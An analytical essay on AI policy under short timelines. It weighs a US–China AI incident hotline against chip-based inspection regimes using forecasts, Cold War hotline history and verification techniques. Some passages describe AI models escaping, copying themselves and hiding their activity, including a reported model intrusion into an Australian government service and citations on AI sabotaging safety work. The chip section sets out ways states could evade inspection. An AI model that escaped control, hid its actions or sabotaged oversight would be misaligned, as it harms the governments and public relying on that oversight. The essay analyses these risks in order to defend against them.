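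The same rule can also count against slow measures, because *B* has to be the benefit in those later worlds too. Ord points out that by 2035 American export controls may have driven China to build a strong chip industry of its own, and other companies may lead AI development. A regime that relies on today's few suppliers of advanced chips could be finished on schedule with little left to inspect. Other people will also have had years to work on the problem, so some of what the regime achieves might have happened without it. Most of the cost is the same in every world, even if AI arrives in the third year of construction. If the regime costs 0.5, its score under the 75% forecast drops from 1.0 to 0.5, and a cheap hotline is again the better choice.

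### When to do which kind of work

In 2014, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord asked whether an hour of work is worth more early or late. One reason to wait is that people are "nearsighted" about time, meaning that distant dangers are hard to make out. Somebody who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

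Other effects favour starting early. Work that corrects the direction of a whole effort is worth more the sooner it happens, and so is work that permanently improves an organisation or attracts more people and money. Some jobs also benefit from an early start because they have what Ord calls serial depth, meaning each stage must be finished before the next can begin, as with the floors of a skyscraper. He thought it plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as the same work done later.

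For governments, this would mean first training officials who understand AI and know their foreign counterparts, since they are useful whatever the final danger is, and leaving rules about particular chips until it is clear which chips matter. But when Ord was writing, a survey of experts gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for human-level AI, and he assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. With perhaps four years left, nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait, because much of the danger is already visible and there may be no later period in which to do the specific work. Serial depth matters more, though Ord was least certain about this effect because business examples suggested that projects need a head start of a couple of years at most. A couple of years made little difference to his plans in 2014, but it is half the time needed to build the inspection regime in the example.

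Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added that nobody knows when the danger will come, and that only people working now can prepare for an early one. He compared a little extra work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years ("soon") with the same amount aimed at AI arriving in the fifty years after that ("later"). When people have little idea how hard a problem is, he reasoned, the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra researcher is worth far more on the neglected problem. This gives

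value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = *p* × *n* × *r*

where *p* is the probability of early arrival divided by that of late arrival, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to the early problem compared with the late one, and *r* is how many times more work the late problem will eventually receive. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, so work on early arrival came out about three times as valuable, even though early arrival seemed much less likely.

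That calculation assumes that work today does not attract more work tomorrow. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that it does, with effort on each problem growing exponentially from its current level. The value of a contribution then depends on how much work people have already done. By the median estimate, the problem of late arrival had received about three times as much work as the problem of early arrival. Since 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, work on late arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

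The inputs were guesses by five to eight people. In the first calculation, multiplying all the lowest estimates gives about 0.1, and multiplying all the highest gives about 150. Ord, who isn't among the forecasters who expect AI soonest, now puts more than half of the probability on its arriving within twenty years, so *p* is above 1. If *p* were 2 and nothing else had changed, work on early arrival would win in both models, by factors of 30 and 6. But many more people now work on the assumption that AI will come soon, which reduces the advantage of that work.

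Cotton-Barratt's argument is also about adding one more worker to an existing effort. A government deciding whether to have any inspections at all needs to know how much good they would do in total. Diminishing returns give a philanthropist a strong reason to concentrate on short timelines, but they are a weaker reason for a government to give up on a treaty that nobody else can sign.

### Would success be worth more if AI came later?

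So far the example has assumed that preventing a disaster is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought questions this in the research note that compares automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Its authors, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, define leverage as the impact that a given effort would have if a particular timeline turned out to be true, leaving aside how likely that timeline is. For work against an AI takeover, the impact is

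reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if no takeover happens

Each of them estimated the value of the future by multiplying four probabilities: that no group of fewer than twenty people ends up controlling nearly everything, that the world avoids other catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics, that people with good enough values hold power, and that those people do not go wrong in working out what they want or in bargaining with others. A score of 1 would mean a nearly ideal future was certain.

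| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor estimates that the future is worth 29% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and MacAskill estimates 54% more. Forethought rounds this range to 30–50%. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

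Forethought considers the 2027 scenario less valuable mainly because a tiny group might seize power during a rapid takeoff, and the 2045 scenario less valuable mainly because authoritarian governments, above all China's, would have more influence. But the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power is only 5–8% higher in 2035 than in 2027, while the chance of good values holding power is 14–22% higher and the chance of avoiding errors of reflection or bargaining is 10–21% higher. Concentrated power explains some of these larger differences too, since a hundred people running the world may also lack good values. Much of the 30–50%, though, comes from what Taylor calls "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was especially unsure about the probability of errors in reflection.

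The arithmetic also seems to contain a slip. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would make the 2035 future about 75% more valuable than the 2045 one, instead of 93%. This doesn't change the ranking. Taylor and MacAskill say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had done the exercise on a different day, and they consider the concept more important than the numbers.

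Even so, an adjustment of this size can change which measure scores higher. Under the 75% forecast, with takeoff speed independent of the arrival date, the hotline led by 0.90 to 0.75. If success is worth 30% more in worlds where AI takes more than four years to arrive, both measures score 0.975. If it is worth 50% more, the inspection regime leads by about 1.13 to 1.03. A government has little reason to drop either measure when a guess that could have come out differently on another day is enough to reverse their order.

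Forethought's conclusions about leverage depend on who is acting and what they want to achieve. For reducing takeover risk, it favours timelines of two to ten years. Within that range, it favours the shorter end for people who can start work today and the longer end for funders, because a new project can't use billions of dollars well in a year. For improving the future in other ways, it favours timelines of more than ten years, mainly because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover.

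Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, weighs similar considerations without numbers. The reasons given for planning around short timelines are that fewer people will have had a chance to help if AI arrives soon, that today's companies and governments are a better guide to who will matter then, and that switching from a short-timeline plan to a long-timeline one is easier than the reverse. The reasons given for planning around long timelines are that people now early in their careers will have more influence by then, that governments may be more receptive, and that some international agreements may need many successive steps to succeed. Delaney leans towards short timelines and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived.

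Two of Delaney's considerations depend on alignment difficulty. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely will expect most of the danger to lie in worlds where AI arrives unusually soon, and should prepare for those. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely may see a realistic chance of success only if there is plenty of time, and should concentrate on long timelines. So people who disagree about alignment difficulty may disagree about which measures to build even if they accept the same timeline forecast.

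All of this treats the arrival of transformative AI as a deadline. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), a forum post, argues instead that the most important decisions about AI will be spread over the years before and after it. The post uses rough figures, endorsed by Greenblatt, that place 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. If this is right, *F* penalizes slow measures too heavily, since an inspection regime finished a year after arrival could still influence much of what matters if takeoff is gradual enough.

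But tlevin then adjusts for leverage, weighting each decision before 2029 by three and each decision after 2036 by one-third. The share before 2029 rises from 15% to 44%, and the share after 2036 falls from 40% to 13%. In the post's example, a two-year master's degree that makes someone 40% more effective is worth taking without this adjustment but not with it. The multipliers come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin concedes that they may be totally wrong. They also rest partly on neglectedness, so they suit an individual choosing a career better than a government choosing a treaty.

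### Can the work be left for later?

If later workers will know more and have better tools, a government might do nothing now and let them build the measure. Astronomers worked out a precise version of this argument for computing. Gottbrath and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that computers double in speed every 18 months. If a calculation would take *T* months on today's machine, someone who waits *s* months before buying a computer will finish after

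*s* + *T* × 2^(−*s*/18) months

*Computational Asteroseismology* cites 26 months as the length of the longest calculation worth starting on present technology. A longer calculation finishes sooner if it is started later, on better technology. For a ten-year calculation, the best plan is to wait 40 months and then compute for 26, which takes five and a half years in all.

The result depends on the astronomers buying one computer and keeping it. If they could move the job to the newest machine at any time, they would finish in under four years by starting at once. People who build international measures can mostly switch like this, because a team that starts drafting inspection rules by hand can use a better AI model as soon as one appears. Waiting saves them money and some wasted effort, but it doesn't help them finish sooner.

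It may well push the date back. The slower measure can be the more urgent one to start. Suppose the chance of arrival under the 40% forecast is 15% within eighteen months and 47% within five years. Starting the hotline a year late then loses 0.10 of its value. Starting the inspection regime a year late loses 0.07 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.21, about twice as much, even though it won't be ready for years either way.

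*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) formally models the choice between acting and waiting. A funder decides each year how much to spend on safety research and on influence over AI developers, while the rest of the money earns interest. In most cases the best plan was to spend between 5% and 35% of the money a year, while the actual rate was at most 3%. If alignment was hard, the best rate for the first decade was about 35% with a median AI arrival date of 2030 and about 5% with one of 2050, so alignment difficulty and timelines interact here too. The model also allows for a warning shortly before AI arrives. If funders could respond by spending 10% of their money over the last six months, the plan achieved 36% more, but the possibility of a warning also made it better to spend faster beforehand.

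Effort is the part of a job that more workers or better tools can shorten. Searching records, writing software, comparing treaty texts and analysing test results are mostly effort. Other tasks need calendar time because they depend on something outside the workers' control, such as a legislature voting, a factory replacing old equipment, or two hostile delegations learning to trust each other. One researcher surveyed for *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) expected AI to speed up data analysis but not peer review or co-authors' replies. Another warned that an automated laboratory running day and night could waste money faster than a human one if it pursued the wrong question.

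Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applies the distinction to people who plan to do safety work at the last moment. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, he accepts that some of the work has to wait, since nobody can check the code of a system that doesn't exist. But he expects new concepts to take years to develop and perhaps years more to win broad agreement. An organisation that suddenly hires a hundred times as many people will get many who need training. Those last-minute workers will also face pressure from less careful rivals.

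Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gives an invented example in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, because the steps within each piece must be done in order. If AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also gets all 900 years of the divisible work done.

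The sequential parts of the work might take less time if AI did them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that automation does more than add researchers, because each copy of an AI system could improve its intelligence and research taste much faster than a human can. A chain of reasoning that takes a person 25 years may then take a machine a month. This is the best argument for leaving difficult research to AI, but it doesn't apply to ratifying a treaty, because faster drafting doesn't make a legislature meet more often.

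AI labour may also not be trustworthy when governments need it. Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* examines strategies that rely on future AI systems to improve safety. Carlsmith's main worries are that people may fail to get the systems' best work or to judge it correctly, that the systems may sabotage this kind of work in particular, and that systems capable enough to help may also be capable of going rogue. Time and political will may also run short. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets similar conditions for handing over almost all safety work and strategic decisions. The AI systems must not be scheming against people, and they must be aligned and competent enough at the tasks that matter, including buying more time. These conditions are easiest to meet if alignment is easy, so a plan to leave everything to AI is not robust to alignment difficulty. It is most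 likely to fail when alignment is hard, which is when governments need help most.

Starting early is not enough if a task takes longer than any likely timeline. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* makes this point about the philosophical problems that would remain after alignment, some of which resemble questions that have seen little progress in 300 years. If transformative AI arrives within a decade, starting that research today rather than next year will hardly matter. The same would be true of an inspection regime that needed thirty years to complete, unless its early stages were useful on their own.

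Ord told Wiblin in August 2026 that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages, but he still wants a balanced portfolio. A government might balance its own by separating the effort each measure needs from the calendar time it takes. It could open negotiations, start training inspectors and begin changing the law this year, because no later tool is likely to make up for time lost on these. The detailed rulebook, and the software that analyses what inspectors find, can wait until better AI is available and people know more about what there is to inspect, as long as somebody has checked that the AI can be trusted to help write them. How much of the verification work should start now depends on its real lead times.

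## Would a hotline between governments help in a fast crisis?

Of the four measures, a hotline is probably the quickest to build. The best-known one, between Washington and Moscow, took less than a year. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a long letter offering a way to end the crisis. The letter took about twelve hours to pass through the American embassy in Moscow, the translators and the telegraph office. Two days later, Khrushchev had his acceptance of Kennedy's terms read out on Radio Moscow because a public broadcast was faster than diplomatic channels.

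American negotiators proposed a direct link on 12 December 1962, at the disarmament talks in Geneva. The Soviet side accepted the idea on 5 April 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August. It ran by telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. It carried only text, so that each side could translate messages properly and think before replying.

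Governments also set up later hotlines quickly once both sides wanted them. The United States and China signed an agreement for a telephone link between their defence ministries in February 2008 and were using it by April, although the Pentagon had been asking for one for years. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government kept quiet for almost three days, and by that October a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents was in force. But governments agreed to the convention only after a reactor disaster, and to the Moscow line only after a near-war. If they wait for a comparable AI disaster before they start on a line, the line may come too late to help.

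### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have started discussing such a channel without a disaster to prompt them. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks between their governments. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel, not a treaty, and the American side kept export controls on chips out of it.

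Less than a week later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The White House did not define "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned at the time that dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

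| Step | Moscow–Washington line | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proposal | 12 December 1962 | 20 September 2026 |
| Agreement in principle | 5 April 1963 | 25–26 September 2026 |
| Signed technical terms | 20 June 1963 | None announced |
| In service | 30 August 1963 | Not announced by 5 December 2026 |

It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. China's commerce ministry says the first AI dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that work on a new round had begun and that the United States and China were building a direct channel for timely warnings. A week later the governments had still not announced a date. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds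 Remain Unclear* also found no public information about who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what either side should do after one.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology, while Xi called for it to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). On 24 November an opinion piece in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as due that month. By 5 December neither government had announced that the dialogue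 had taken place or that the channel was open. Officials may be exchanging test messages in private, but no government or company can plan around a channel on that possibility alone.

That is not a long delay yet. On 5 December, 71 days had passed since the White House announcement, the same time the Moscow line took from signature to service. But nobody has announced a signed text for the AI channel, so it is fairer to count from the agreement in principle. The Moscow line opened 147 days after that point, and at the same pace the AI channel would open on 19 February 2027. Even if it opened a year later than that, it would be in time on most forecasts, though perhaps not on those that put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

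Agreeing what to report is the hard part of the remaining work. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what China and the United States have to settle: which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. They would first need to agree on what counts as a major risk. Diplomats settled similar questions about nuclear reactors within five months of Chernobyl, but they could build on an established science of measuring radiation, whereas there is no agreed unit for how far an AI model has slipped out of control.

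### From the first sign to the first action

A hotline shortens only one part of a government's response. The whole response time is

detect + report + decide to warn + send + believe + act

and each term can be the slow one.

Detection starts inside a company, which may not be looking in the right place. Suppose a model under test gets into another firm's server and copies some files without breaking anything. Neither firm notices until two months later, when the developer finds the intrusion during a routine review of its logs and reports it.

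If a company takes two months, or about 1,440 hours, to notice that a few files have been copied, and sending a warning to Beijing takes another hour, a line twice as fast would save half an hour out of 1,441. In a takeoff lasting ten weeks, a two-month delay in noticing would leave about ten days for everything else. A company would probably notice a catastrophe much sooner, since an attack on a power grid is harder to overlook than a few copied files. But the early signs of a catastrophe may be just as small as copied files, and a system that hides what it is doing will try to keep them small.

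The company then has to tell its government. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident, so the law does nothing about slow detection. The report goes to a state emergency office, where someone has to realise that it is relevant to the Chinese government.

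Next, officials have to decide whether to warn a rival. Doing so means admitting a failure and may reveal what the country's best systems can do. In a discouraging example from March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies had had a hotline for decades, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it to explain. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later. The missile carried no warhead and hit nothing important, which may be the main reason the silence did no lasting damage.

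Sending the message is the easy part, but even that can go wrong. When the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin first used the Moscow line in a crisis, in June 1967, his message arrived at the Pentagon. Robert McNamara, then Defense Secretary, later recalled his surprise that the line ended there, and he had to have it extended to the White House.

A warning can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. Norway told Russia weeks in advance about a scientific rocket that it launched on 25 January 1995. The notice never got to the Russian radar operators, who took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. An AI alert could similarly reach a trade ministry but not a cyber command.

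Finally, officials have to act on the warning. If they learn that an escaped model is running in three commercial data centres, they have to find the operators and persuade or compel them to shut the machines down. They can do that in an afternoon if they already have the operators' telephone numbers and the legal power to order a shutdown. Otherwise, the model will have time to copy itself elsewhere while they try to get both.

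The earlier calculation assumed that a hotline takes effect within a day and so works in every kind of takeoff, which is reasonable for the line itself. But if detection and reporting take two months, the hotline may work only in a gradual takeoff. Its value under the 75% forecast then falls from 0.90 to 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.54, below the inspection regime's 0.75. Spending on monitoring inside AI companies, and on a duty to report within hours, could therefore do more for a hotline than spending on the line.

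### Do governments use hotlines?

The best evidence that hotlines help comes from the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty hotline messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson sent aircraft from the Sixth Fleet to investigate and used the hotline to tell Soviet Premier Kosygin why, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flights for an intervention. Two days later Kosygin threatened military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. The two leaders kept writing to each other while Johnson moved the fleet closer, and a ceasefire followed that day.

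A more recent success came on 10 May 2025, after four days of fighting between India and Pakistan. Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart at 15:35 Indian time, and they agreed to stop firing at 17:00. A ceasefire 85 minutes after a call is fast enough for most crises that people worry about. But foreign governments had been pressing both countries to stop, and both governments had already decided to end the fighting before the two officers spoke. Within hours, each side accused the other of violating the ceasefire.

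The United States and China have a much worse record. They agreed on a direct line between their presidents in 1998. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, who did not take a call for about a week. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan on 1 April 2001, Chinese officials left the US ambassador's calls unanswered, and about twelve hours passed before he got a meeting. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers. China declined, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for one.

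A line existed in each of these cases. Chinese officials often can't speak before the leadership has agreed on a position, and refusing a call is also a way to show anger. Chinese strategists have also objected that crisis safeguards make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China. An escaped AI system might be different, because both countries would be in danger and neither would be answering an accusation. But in all three cases one side blamed the other from the start, and a government under attack by an American or Chinese model may well do the same.

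Scholars tend to regard hotlines as useful but limited. Thomas Schelling, who had argued for a direct line before 1962, called it a good idea rather than a great one in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Steven Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2021) traces how other pairs of rivals adopted the Moscow model. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche discussed the new channel in light of the Cold War contacts. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, the two countries still don't share criteria for when an incident deserves a warning or an understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

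The effect of a hotline is hard to measure. Governments keep many of the messages secret, there have been few crises, and the leaders who use a hotline are probably the ones who already want to avoid a conflict. Even without a hotline, Johnson and Kosygin might have avoided a clash in 1967 by sending telegrams. The record suggests that a hotline helps leaders who want to show restraint do so faster, but there is little evidence that it makes leaders more willing to show restraint.

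### Crises that a call can settle

A hotline call works best when the danger comes from a mistaken belief. Suppose an American company's model gets loose during testing and breaks into Chinese hospital computers. Chinese analysts mistake this for a deliberate American attack on civilians and begin to plan a response. A warning that arrives within hours, with enough technical detail to identify the model and block it, could stop that response. The call only has to change what officials in Beijing believe, so it hardly matters how capable the model will be in a month.

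Something similar has happened between friendly countries. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. EconoTimes mentions the case alongside the US–China talks, though a line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. The incident would probably also have fallen below the threshold of a national security event that Bessent proposed. With a threshold that high, officials may first use the line during a disaster, without ever having handled a smaller case together.

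Coordinating a shutdown is harder than changing a government's beliefs. If copies of a model are running in both countries, switching them off in only one may achieve little. The two governments have to agree on what to look for and when to act, which they can do by phone in a day. Each also has to trust that the other isn't keeping a copy. That requires verification, which may take far longer than the emergency allows.

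A call is least useful when capability is rising faster than leaders can confer. If capability, however one measures it, doubles every *D* days and governments take *d* days to respond, then it grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(*d*/*D*)

The first column below uses a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's current figure for time horizons, and the second uses two weeks, as in the late stage of the earlier accelerating example.

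| Time before governments act | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days of talks | ×1.07 | ×1.6 |
| Two-month delay, then ten days of talks | ×1.6 | ×32 |

At the current pace, the system would barely change while leaders talked for ten days. At the faster pace, they may still finish in time if they learn of the problem at once. After a two-month delay, the system would be 32 times as capable as when the problem arose. The formula is crude because nobody knows how danger grows with capability, but it shows that a delay in starting the talks is a much bigger problem than the time the talks take.

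Leaders may also not want to talk. A government whose company is pulling ahead might see a call as giving away its lead, and its rival might respond to the news by racing harder or by attacking data centres. A hotline lets them propose a joint pause, but the pause could begin within days only if officials had already drafted its terms. Other measures that depend on early warning also need such preparation.

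Some crises end before anyone can use a hotline. If a cyberattack does its damage in an hour, a hotline can help only afterward, though that is when a government decides whether to retaliate. Caixin similarly points out that incident notices work only after something has gone wrong, and argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

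### Lies, false alarms and silence

Governments can lie over a hotline. In December 1979 President Carter used the Moscow line to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, and Carter told a television interviewer that this was false. With AI, the obvious lie would be to call an attack an accident. A government that had ordered its systems to cripple a rival's banks could say that a model had escaped.

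How much that possibility matters depends on how often guilty governments lie. Suppose AI agents attack a country's banks, and its government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival ordered the attack and a 70% chance that a system escaped. An innocent rival would send a warning 90% of the time. A guilty one would send a false warning 30% of the time, since exposure would be costly. Then

chance of a deliberate attack after a warning = (0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5%

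and after silence it is (0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 75%. A warning calms the victim a good deal, though it will sometimes calm a victim who ought to be alarmed. If guilty governments sent false warnings 90% of the time, a message would tell the victim nothing, and the estimate would stay at 30%, the same as with no line at all. Lying can make a hotline worthless, but it harms only a government that believes more than it should.

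This is most of the case for the reply that silence is worse. But the same example also shows why slow detection is dangerous. Suppose the innocent rival's companies are so slow to notice problems that the rival sends a timely warning only 45% of the time. If no warning comes, the victim should put the chance of a deliberate attack at about 35%. A victim who still assumes that an innocent rival would have called will put it at 75%, and may retaliate against a government that didn't know about the incident. Two countries that open a line should therefore tell each other how quickly their companies can detect an incident, even if the answer is embarrassing.

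False alarms do harm more slowly, because if American officials pass on every odd thing a model does, their Chinese counterparts will eventually stop reading. But if they report only when they are certain of a catastrophe, they will report too late. The governments could grade messages by severity, with technical staff exchanging routine notices and only the gravest going to leaders. Reports of small cases would also let each side check the other's accuracy and learn whether to trust its warnings. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to establish a habit of talking before a crisis occurs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

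### Keeping a line alive for twenty years

The Moscow line was in place for almost four years before its first crisis. Operators tested it every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones, often by sending apolitical passages of literature. The tests were worthwhile, since a bulldozer near Copenhagen and a farmer's plough in Finland each cut the cable. The equipment also aged, and in September 1971 the two governments agreed to replace the cable with satellite links, which came into service in January 1978. The replacement took more than six years, far longer than setting up the original line, so a government that expects a long wait for a crisis has to start each upgrade well before the old system fails.

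A hotline's staff are harder to replace than its cables. American and Chinese officials opened a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the change of government in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to who staffed it. A hotline that has to last until the 2040s will have to operate through at least four more American presidential elections, so it needs career officials at both ends.

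They also need to be the right officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the Geneva dialogue largely as a way to stabilise relations, while the United States saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. In a crisis, a Chinese diplomat without technical staff could pass on a warning about a model's behaviour but not judge whether it made sense.

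Trade negotiators now coordinate much of the AI agenda, as Fudan University notes, citing Reuters. This helps because the trade teams meet often and know each other, but it also exposes the incident line to disputes over tariffs and chips. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that the dispute was unresolved when the leaders parted. A government angry about trade can cancel a trade meeting and lose little, but if the same officials run the incident line, it may stop too, as military contacts did after the balloon. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing in writing to keep the line open and staffed whatever else they suspend. Trump and Xi could make that agreement at the G20 in December, where they expect to meet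 again, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

The definition of an incident must also be kept up to date. A list that negotiators write for the models of 2026 will probably be of little use in 2046, and the officers on duty will need retraining every time the technology changes. Hourly test messages can't show whether they are ready, because the tests skip the step of noticing an incident. A better exercise would simulate an incident inside an AI company, without telling the people who are supposed to notice it, and measure how long it takes someone in the other capital to act.

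## Can verification of AI agreements be ready in time?

Two governments can agree by telephone to shut down an escaped AI model, but each then has to trust that the other has not kept a copy. A longer agreement needs that trust for years. If the United States and China agreed to pause automated AI research, each would want evidence that the other had stopped, because it might never catch up if the other gained a lead in secret. The earlier comparison of a hotline with an inspection regime assumed that inspections would take four years to set up. Actual estimates range from a few months to more than five years, and much of the difference depends on how much access governments will give foreign inspectors.

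Most verification proposals focus on chips, because data and algorithms are far easier to copy and hide. Inspectors would want to know where the chips are, what they are running, and whether the model that passed a safety test is the one in use. Governments could soon have crude ways to check each of these, but more discreet ways still need research.

### Where are the chips?

Governments could verify an agreement crudely by counting AI chips. Each government would declare its chips, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody could move one unseen. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that governments could start this immediately if they granted each other access.

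Auditors can then compare the declarations with chipmakers' sales records. This is practical because few companies make the key parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands alone makes the machines that print them, and three firms supply the fast memory they need. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. A secret project with 100,000 chips would need a tenth of that million, or half of one per cent of the world's stock.

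Satellite images can reveal large data centres, but smaller ones are harder to spot. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers, which are rare on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

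A government that wanted to cheat would therefore use many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer splitting a 100,000-chip training run among twenty sites with 5,000 chips each. If the split made the run 30% more expensive, a state could easily afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, so satellites could miss all twenty. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. If every new chip is registered as it leaves the factory, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement.

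The more discreet method is to have chips report their own location. A server sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

and a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers together can narrow down the position without anyone visiting the data centre. However, anybody who extracts the key can answer on the chip's behalf from somewhere else, so the method is only as good as the chip's resistance to tampering by a determined state.

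### What are they running?

Suppose both countries have declared their chips and promised not to train any large models, but may keep running existing ones for customers. Inspectors could check this crudely by reading the code, or the countries could limit the cabling between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a few dozen or a few hundred chips are enough to answer a customer's question. Operators could group their chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and only enough capacity between pods to carry text. An inspector can check this by looking at the equipment, without learning any trade secrets. The restriction would also stop some models from producing images or video, and it would no longer prevent large-scale training if developers learned to train over slow links.

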